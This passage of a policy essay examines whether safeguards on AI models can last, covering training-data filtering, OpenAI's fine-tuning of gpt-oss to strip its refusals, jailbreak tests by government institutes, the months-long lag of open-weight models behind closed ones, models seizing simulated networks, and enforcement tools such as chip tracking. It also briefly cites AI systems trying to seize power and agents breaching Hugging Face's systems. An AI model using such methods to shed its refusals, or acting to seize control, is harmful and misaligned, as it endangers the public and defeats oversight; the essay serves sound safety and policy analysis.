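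The 10,000 steps also come from the researchers' own attack, and the history of tamper-resistant training is a reason to wait for outsiders to replicate the result. O'Brien and colleagues say different attacks could probably extract more from their models. O'Brien and Casper co-wrote the later review that treats filtering as promising, so it is not independent confirmation.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it can suppress precise knowledge that occurs in only a few documents, such as facts about a virus, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering is least promising for cyberattacks, because a model that writes good software has already learned a lot about how software fails.

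If a developer leaves out everything a terrorist might want to know about viruses, the model also becomes less useful to vaccine researchers. A closed model can give a verified scientist an answer that it withholds from other people, but the developer of an open-weight model has to leave the information out for everyone.

### Supplying what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version the model saw only the question, while in the "open-book" version it also saw the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, even though they had never learned the subject, because they could read the summary.

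The researchers found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking could not reliably answer questions on those subjects even when the prompt contained the answer. But circuit breaking is added after a model's initial training, and fine-tuning removes it. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the relevant information in the prompt.

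It is unclear how much this weakness matters. An attacker who has the right paper could read it without a model, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in such cases. But a person with no training in biology may not understand the paper or know which one to look for. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search for answers in their own field more effectively than non-experts, and they expect the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can search the web is much worse at complex tasks than one that has that knowledge.

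The answer would show whether filtering can prevent a catastrophe or only lower a test score. In the laboratory trial described earlier, many novices asked a model for advice, used the wrong materials and failed. A filtered model might give similarly bad advice because it would not identify which of several published methods was sound. But it might also work out good advice from a few textbooks, and more capable models will presumably be better at this.

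The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The provider could then grant or withdraw access without training a second model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Safeguards in an open-weight model may not last, so a developer can test before release what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release the fine-tuned versions.

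The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for the results its trainers want. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Then they trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

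The altered model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed largely intact. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent, so the released model's score did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one percentage point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with the organization SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. The altered model could not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

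The additional training made little difference in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused the hacking exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove. None of the models, including o3, could complete the more realistic simulated attacks without hints. The altered model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even thorough fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company therefore published the weights because it judged that the model could not do enough harm without its safeguards, not because it expected the safeguards to last. Its decision depended on the replacement argument's first premise, that an attacker needs help from a more capable AI than this one.

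Such a judgment applies to one model and may not hold for the next. Wallace and colleagues write that if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach the High level. They also list ways they could have underestimated gpt-oss. For example, their training sets were fairly small, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

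The study also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what they could already do, because on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well. This comparison is relevant to a single release, but it has the same flaw as rating each jailbreak by what other models already allow. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a high level of danger even if each adds little, so they recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

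OpenAI had less encouraging results from filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as one would expect from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received all of this data. This is possibly because halving a dataset removes few facts, since a filter has to find nearly every copy of a fact to remove it. If a fact appears in 20 documents and a developer deletes half the dataset at random, the chance that all 20 disappear is about one in a million.

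### The defenses in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025.

| Safety measure | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Testing what tampering can do | 1 (gpt-oss) |
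| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies of the model | 0 |

Developers may have taken measures that they did not report. Of the six reports that mention the first measure, two give it no more than three sentences. But a developer that had found a durable safeguard would have had good reason to advertise it.

Concordia AI and Z.AI reach a similar conclusion in their framework. Anyone with the weights can modify them in many ways besides fine-tuning, including some that developers routinely use to make a model smaller or cheaper to run. The framework states that current off-the-shelf safeguards "typically fail" across this range of modifications. The admission is notable because Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, and its report on the earlier GLM-4.5 was among those that mentioned none of the five measures. The framework describes data filtering as one of the most durable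 defenses but recommends combining it with others.

Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models require a lot of computing power and technical skill to run and even more to fine-tune. Few people could remove the refusals from a leading model, though many could do so with a small one at home. The danger may therefore be smaller than the failure of the safeguards suggests.

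This barrier can be roughly estimated from the cost of renting chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Eight chips of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks have just enough memory to hold it. Renting them for a week at $3 an hour each would cost about $4,000, and fine-tuning would need several times as much memory. This expense would deter someone acting on impulse, but an organization like Aum Shinrikyo could easily pay it.

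The cost of modifying the model is also a weaker barrier than the cost of running it, because only one group has to pay for the modification. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users. Those users need only enough computing power to run it, which they may be able to rent from a company that has already installed the model.

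Some researchers are trying to withhold part of a model instead of protecting all of it. Concordia AI and Z.AI mention recent work that confines selected capabilities to separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer can publish the model without the dangerous modules. This resembles the gradient routing that Wybitul proposed for closed models, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on a small scale. If it worked for large models, a developer could train one model, then give verified scientists the complete version and the public a version without advanced virology. The public version could still use information that someone supplied.

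In another approach, called split deployment, the user's computer runs most of the model and the developer's servers run the rest. The user cannot run the model without the developer, who can therefore cut off access. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct the missing portion if it is small, and researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty grows with its size. Constant communication between the user's computer and the servers slows the model down. Split deployment also gives up some of the independence that people want from open weights, since the developer would know when each user was running the model and might be able to infer what they were asking.

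A developer can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, citing dual-use risks, then widened access and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not make the safeguards last longer after release.

### The privacy case for local models

Developers' lack of control over open-weight models also gives users privacy that closed models can't match. A person who runs a model on their own computer does not have to trust a company to delete their conversations or keep its staff from reading them. No provider can misinterpret a question about poison and call the police. A court can still order the user to hand over their computer, but it cannot obtain the conversations of millions of people from one company.

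Individuals can have this protection too, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have built their private forms of monitoring for organizations. Somebody with a suitable computer and an open-weight model can ask about an illness, a crime they witnessed or a government they fear without creating a record outside that computer. A hospital or a law firm can keep confidential files on its own premises, and people without a reliable internet connection can still use the model.

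Local models also benefit people who have nothing to hide. Nobody can take away a model that is already on a user's own machine, whereas Anthropic's customers had to wait when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in response to the US government's order. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that open weights let outside researchers check developers' safety claims, help defenders investigate software weaknesses on their own systems, and spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

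Universal safeguards would in principle preserve this privacy, because a refusal built into the weights works without a provider monitoring it. If such refusals lasted, people could have local models that nobody monitored and that still would not help make a weapon. Open-weight models would then be the best example of safeguards replacing surveillance. The failure of tamper resistance therefore harms privacy as well as security.

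Developers currently cannot see what people ask an open-weight model running on their own hardware. This protects a woman asking about an abortion, but it also protects someone asking for help with a pathogen. If that person has removed the model's refusals, no one monitors their attempts or closes their account. Only something outside the model can still stop them, such as a DNA supplier that checks its orders or surveillance that reaches into their home.

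The cost of hardware reduces both the privacy benefit and the danger of the most capable open-weight models. Few individuals can afford the computers that a trillion-parameter model needs, so many users of large open-weight models rely on a company to run them. That company can read their requests, keep records and install classifiers, just as the provider of a closed model can. Fully private use is mostly limited to smaller models and to organizations with their own hardware. If those smaller models cannot help someone cause a catastrophe, even when they refuse nothing, people can use them privately at little risk to others.

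A rule that treated all open weights as dangerous would thus sacrifice a lot of privacy for little security. It would make more sense to test each model as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by estimating how much harm a skilled and well-funded person could do with it after removing every safeguard they can. A model that passes needs neither lasting refusals nor surveillance of its users. But it must also be less capable than one that fails, at least in dangerous subjects. How long useful open models can keep passing depends partly on how closely they follow the leading closed ones.

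## How long coverage lasts when other developers are close behind

When a dangerous capability first appears, usually only one or two developers have it. If they are careful, every model with that capability has safeguards. That stops being true once another developer builds a comparable model and publishes the weights or leaves the safeguards out. The sixth premise of the replacement argument, that every capable model people can get has safeguards, may therefore hold for some months and then fail.

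### Why one model without safeguards is enough

In the earlier example, nineteen of twenty capable models have safeguards. A determined attacker uses the one that doesn't and gets as much help as if coverage were zero. Increasing the number of protected models from ten to nineteen makes no difference to this attacker.

An unprotected model is easy to find because users tell each other which models refuse least, and government testers publish reports that name models with weak safeguards.

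Careless or impulsive attackers may not look for a model without safeguards. If one of twenty models has none, someone who tries three at random and then gives up has a 15 per cent chance of reaching it. Most people, though, use a chatbot they already know, as the attacker at Tumbler Ridge did even after her ban. Safeguards on a few popular services can therefore stop many impulsive attackers even if dozens of obscure models have none.

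Suppose safeguards on the popular models stop nine out of ten would-be attackers. This prevents most of the harm if each attacker does limited damage, but under Bostrom's assumptions about the apocalyptic residual it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only about 25 per cent (one of the four tenfold steps). The actual reduction is probably smaller, because people who keep looking for an unprotected model are likely to be more patient and skilled than those who give up.

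### Measuring the lag

The protected period starts when a dangerous capability first appears and ends when an attacker can obtain and afford to run an unsafeguarded model that has it. Its length is roughly the lag between the leading model and the first comparable open-weight one, plus the time someone needs to remove any refusals, plus any further wait until the attacker can afford the computing. Removing refusals is quick and cheap, so the lag between models matters most.

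The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

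This is a lenient test, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of recalculations with resampled data. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. Open-weight developers do not seem to be catching up on this measure. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

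*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures only hacking ability. It compares Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

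Several other measurements fall in a similar range. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembles. The technology news site The Decoder reports a figure from Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer hacking figure, from October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index of general benchmarks.

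| Ability | Who measured it | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General | yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models as a group | 5.7 |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
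| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

A developer only a few months behind can still have a much less capable model if the leaders have just made a large advance. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

None of these figures applies directly to biology. Epoch AI's index is an average over many subjects, and a model can match another's average while being much worse at virology. AISI states that its results cannot be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The lag in biology could be longer if open-weight developers filter their training data well, or if useful help requires specialized data that few companies have. It could also be shorter if novices need only sound advice on basic laboratory work, which models can learn from ordinary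 textbooks.

### A worked example

AISI also built Zero Energy, a simulated network that is much better defended than its predecessors and has no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

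The capability has therefore existed since at least September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI found, a comparable one would arrive between January and April 2027. Epoch AI's general figure of four months also gives January, and its October figure for hacking gives March or April.

The cost of running the model would extend the protected period only slightly. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and open-weight models have so far been cheaper to run than the closed models they match.

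These dates are rough. AISI warns that its lag figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026. The Zero Energy result also overstates what the models could do against a real company. The network had no security staff to respond, some Windows protections were off, and a router fault made the attack easier than AISI intended.

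### What shortens the protected period

Theft of a model's weights can reduce the lag to almost nothing. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry the terabyte or so of a trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed would stretch the theft to about three months, leaving more time to notice it. But the limit would also have to leave room for the answers that the developer's computers send to millions of users.

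If a model's weights are stolen, the length of the protected period depends on who stole them. A government would probably keep them secret, so other attackers would gain nothing. A criminal group might sell them, and anyone who published them would end the protected period for everybody. Thieves could also use one leading model to help steal another. The Zero Energy test is relevant to this risk because the models' goal was to gain control of the research systems of a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research.

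Developers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. They send the leading model many prompts, collect the answers, and train their model to give similar ones. This does not require the leading model's weights and is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The leading company may struggle to detect it because the requests can look like those of any large customer.

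Safeguards may slow this kind of copying. If a model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few for another model to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. If refusals are part of the reason, they lengthen the protected period, even though they don't safeguard the copy itself.

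Cheaper training also shortens the period of coverage. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI improved GLM-5.2's coding and its ability to carry out tasks independently solely by fine-tuning it, without training another large model from scratch. Z.AI announced the resulting model, GLM-5.3, in August, two months after GLM-5.2. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, anyone with enough data and expertise could try to improve it in the same way.

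### What lengthens it

The largest open-weight models are expensive to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). Going by the earlier estimate for a trillion-parameter model, running Kimi K3 would take about 24 specialized chips and cost about $12,000 a week.

Attackers can avoid most of this expense by paying a company that already runs the model. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in its simulated networks would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. However, that company can see the requests and could block or report them.

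People who use only their own computers have to wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading models within a year. On these figures, safeguards would protect against a group that can rent hardware for four to seven months, and against someone working at home for up to a year.

Developers can also delay releasing their weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the planned delay was two weeks. That adds only about a tenth to a lag of four to seven months.

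Some companies have withheld the weights of their newer models. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through a paid or hosted service, although both companies published the weights of many earlier models. Withholding weights only helps until another company publishes an equally capable model. If the three best open-weight developers all stopped publishing, the protected period would last until the fourth caught up.

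### The safeguards of the developers who follow

The protected period would not end when another developer caught up if that developer's safeguards also held. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, as the public could use them in July 2026. The results for GLM-5.2 were mixed:

- **Openly malicious hacking requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
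- **Building exploits.** On 10 longer tasks that required the model to develop an exploit but stated no malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models in the test, but many more than the American models, and in more detail.

Kimi K3 had weaker safeguards against hacking. The British and American institutes tested it together shortly after its release on 16 July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the model helped develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting. Park notes that Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights four days after this finding. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short hacking tasks, but the refusals barely hindered the testers.

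CAISI's comparison is partly between closed and open-weight models, so these differences cannot be attributed to nationality alone. CAISI tested the American models through commercial services, with the companies' classifiers switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. Z.AI and DeepSeek may have additional filters on their own services, which CAISI did not test. The comparison also covers only two American developers, so it provides no evidence about Google, Meta or xAI.

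Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the developer's filters and remove the refusals, so neither is likely to stop a determined attacker. GLM-5.2's refusals may still discourage someone who asks an openly malicious question and gives up, but they do little to extend the protected period against anyone else.

### Using the time to prepare

Temporary coverage can still help if defenders use the time well. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the most capable closed models before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. If defenders find a software flaw and repair it everywhere, attackers who later get an equally capable model cannot exploit it, so the safeguards need to last only until the repairs are complete.

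Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program of early access for defenders, follows this reasoning. Some of the clearest results with its model, Claude Mythos Preview, come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both more capable models and the developers' better techniques for directing the models and filtering the results.

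An earlier collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla shows that defenders can finish within the protected period. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. It sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148, months before GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could no longer use those 22 flaws against anyone who had installed the update.

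These figures count repairs, not prevented attacks, and nobody knows how many serious flaws remain. Firefox is also an unusually favorable case because Mozilla controls the program, employs people who can repair it, and can send updates directly to users.

Even Mozilla's fixes can help attackers for a time, because a fix to open-source software becomes public before every user has the update, and the change in the code can reveal the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, but this protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the code.

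Defenders therefore have to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair installed before the protected period ends. If finding and repairing the flaw take a month each and installation takes two, the work just fits into a four-month lag. If a hospital needs a year to replace the software on its equipment, attackers have the capability for five to eight months before the hospital is ready.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a dispute over whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics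 within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Defenders may also fail to use the time they have. In June, security leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that disputes in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Help Net Security reported that in December, after the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was still urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

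### When preparation is not enough

Defenders will need repeated rounds of repairs, because each new capability starts a new protected period. If the lag stays at four to seven months, attackers will always have access to models about that far behind the best ones. This is tolerable if a lead of a few months lets defenders with the newest models keep their systems secure. That may be possible for a browser, where each repair permanently removes a flaw and most users update automatically.

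If attacking is easier than defending, a lead of a few months is not enough. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out that defenders have to protect many weak points while an attacker needs to find only one. They are writing about AI systems that try to seize power, but the same applies to people who misuse AI. They also argue that layers of defense can fail if an attacker needs to win in only one domain. For example, excellent cybersecurity would not help against an attacker who could win with a pathogen. They conclude that the overall balance between offense and defense remains uncertain.

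Biological defenses are particularly hard to complete in a few months. The new American policy on screening synthetic DNA, issued in November 2026, will take full effect 11 months later, and even then it will not cover privately funded buyers. If a model gained a dangerous biological capability on the day the government issued the policy, and an open-weight model matched it seven months later, attackers would have four months to use the open-weight model before the policy took full effect. Developing a vaccine in advance would require knowing which pathogen the attackers would choose.

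## Enforcing safeguards on every developer

Safeguards protect people for only a few months if the developers who catch up with the leader leave them out. To keep coverage complete for longer, someone has to get every developer of a capable model to install safeguards and notice when one doesn't. The seventh premise of the replacement argument is that this oversight can be less intrusive than the surveillance of users it replaces. Whether that is true depends on how many developers are reluctant and who they are.

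### Four kinds of reluctant developer

Some developers leave out safeguards through carelessness and others because they object on principle. Some have a government that protects them from foreign law, and a few may want to cause harm. The table gives a rough estimate of what could change their behavior.

| Developer | Standards | Law | Trade pressure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Often enough | Yes | Rarely needed | Not needed |
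| Objects on principle | Rarely enough | Yes, unless it moves abroad | If it sells abroad | Hard to justify |
| Protected by a state | If its government or customers want them | Only its own government's | Partly | At the risk of war |
| Malicious | No | If the police can identify it | No, though export controls can limit its chips | Yes, if someone finds it in time |

Careless developers are the easiest to influence. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would have considered too dangerous. They note that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A developer that skips such steps may not object to safeguards. If a good classifier adds only about 1 per cent to computing costs, pressure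 from a large customer may be enough to get the developer to use one.

Other developers believe that restrictions make people less safe. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find faults in open models that would go unnoticed in closed ones. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Meta and over 230 other companies and organizations also signed it. The letter accepts rigorous testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", so most signatories would probably obey a law that required tests. But a rule that applies only after harm has been demonstrated would not prevent the first harm, which could be a pandemic.

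A state can protect a developer from foreign courts. This matters because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out. American officials have tried trade pressure. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of American models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Because the complaint was about copying, the threat of sanctions gives a company no reason to add safeguards.

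Trade pressure can also backfire. Brookings warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation, and Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. The Chinese government has more direct influence over Chinese companies. Uren mentions reports that it is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and he doubts it will long tolerate the release of powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

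Malicious developers rarely need to build a model, because removing the refusals from a published one is much cheaper. Standards and trade pressure do not sway them, so enforcers have to find them or deny them the weights and chips they need.

The last resort for enforcing safeguards is force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states already deter each other from racing for AI dominance, because each could sabotage the other's projects with anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence is meant to stop attempts to dominate other states, and a threat of war would not be very credible if the complaint were that a model refuses too few harmful requests. An attack on a data center also cannot destroy weights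 that people have already downloaded.

### What each instrument has to observe

To counter malicious groups, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose nonproliferation measures modeled on the controls that keep uranium and nerve agents away from terrorists. The measures are to track advanced chips, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and have companies install safeguards. The table includes these measures and some alternatives.

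| Instrument | What someone must observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and audits | A developer's models, tests and security | Developers can work abroad or in secret |
| Limits on releasing weights | Which models developers plan to publish | One leaked copy is enough |
| Chip tracking | Where each advanced chip is and who has it | A small number of missing chips is still useful |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power | They do not show what the customer does with it |
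| Safeguards in hardware | A chip's location, condition and sometimes its type of work | Older chips lack them |
| Treaty with inspections | Data centers and large training runs | Rival states have to agree |

Under a licensing system, a developer needs government permission to train or release a capable model. Officials or auditors have to see the developer's test results and test the model themselves, but they don't need users' conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues want compulsory government testing, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They doubt licensing would work, because the best safeguards may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

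One proposed alternative to licensing is to presume a developer partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause major harm. This gives a company a reason to improve its safeguards without being told how. But the incentive is weakest for catastrophes. If an attack causes $1 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 billion can pay for at most a thousandth of it.

**Limits on releasing weights.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Officials could easily check published models, since anyone can download them, and could order hosting sites to remove those that break the rule, but somebody may already have made a copy. An effective limit therefore requires testing models before release, so officials have to know which unreleased models exist.

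Under a chip-tracking system, sellers of advanced chips would apply for a license that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record might not need a license, but would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers to compare the chips with the records, and cameras that reveal tampering would watch the chips between visits. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed any chips they reported as obsolete. Satellites can help find large undeclared data centers.

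The comparison with uranium works better for training a leading model than for running one, because training takes many thousands of chips. By the earlier estimate, 24 chips are enough to run Kimi K3. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, the missing 10,000 could run about 400 copies. Chip tracking can therefore stop a terrorist group from training its own leading model, but probably not from running one that somebody has published.

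**Identity checks by cloud providers.** People who can't buy chips can rent them, so cloud companies, which already know who pays the bill, could verify who their large customers are. But they can't tell from a customer's identity whether the customer is running a model with its safeguards removed. To find out, they would have to examine the customer's work, which might include the conversations of everyone who uses the customer's service.

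**Safeguards in hardware.** A chip can help enforce rules about its own use. Computers at known locations can check where the chip is by sending it signals and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country.

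A chip could also be set to stop working unless its maker regularly renews its authorization, to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to require permission before switching from running models to training them. Much of this could be done by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in software. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would not be perfectly secure, but expect protection to improve as owners replace old chips. Old chips could still run old models, however, including any dangerous ones.

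A treaty could let inspectors visit data centers to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, but the inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the data center complies. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI system.

States that distrust each other have cooperated on dangerous materials before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither wanted terrorists to get them. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument about AI. He thinks safety testing would have to include China to be effective, and that limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is also in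 China's interest. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a model for their ban, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Existing laws use only a few of these instruments, mostly disclosure and audits. The table shows what the main ones require of developers.

| Rule | Status at the end of November 2026 | What it requires | Main gap |
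|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security | The Commission relies heavily on what developers declare |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Developers largely choose their own safeguards |
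| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers will have similar duties | Smaller developers are exempt |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers must protect their weights and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits | Preventing theft does not prevent publication |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | In force since 2023 | Providers must follow rules on content, intellectual property and users' rights | Little emphasis on testing for dangerous capabilities |
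| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary |

The American entries draw mainly on Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the rules, and Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Tam adds that Connecticut requires channels for reporting risks inside companies and protects whistleblowers. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills on compulsory audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Details of the accord come from the Associated Press, which reported that six technology companies had signed it. The description of Chinese law comes from Özcan and colleagues and dates from July 2025, so it may miss later changes.

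None of these rules appears to set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as how many hours they must withstand expert testers. A developer could publish a framework, follow it and still release a model that anyone can jailbreak in ten minutes.

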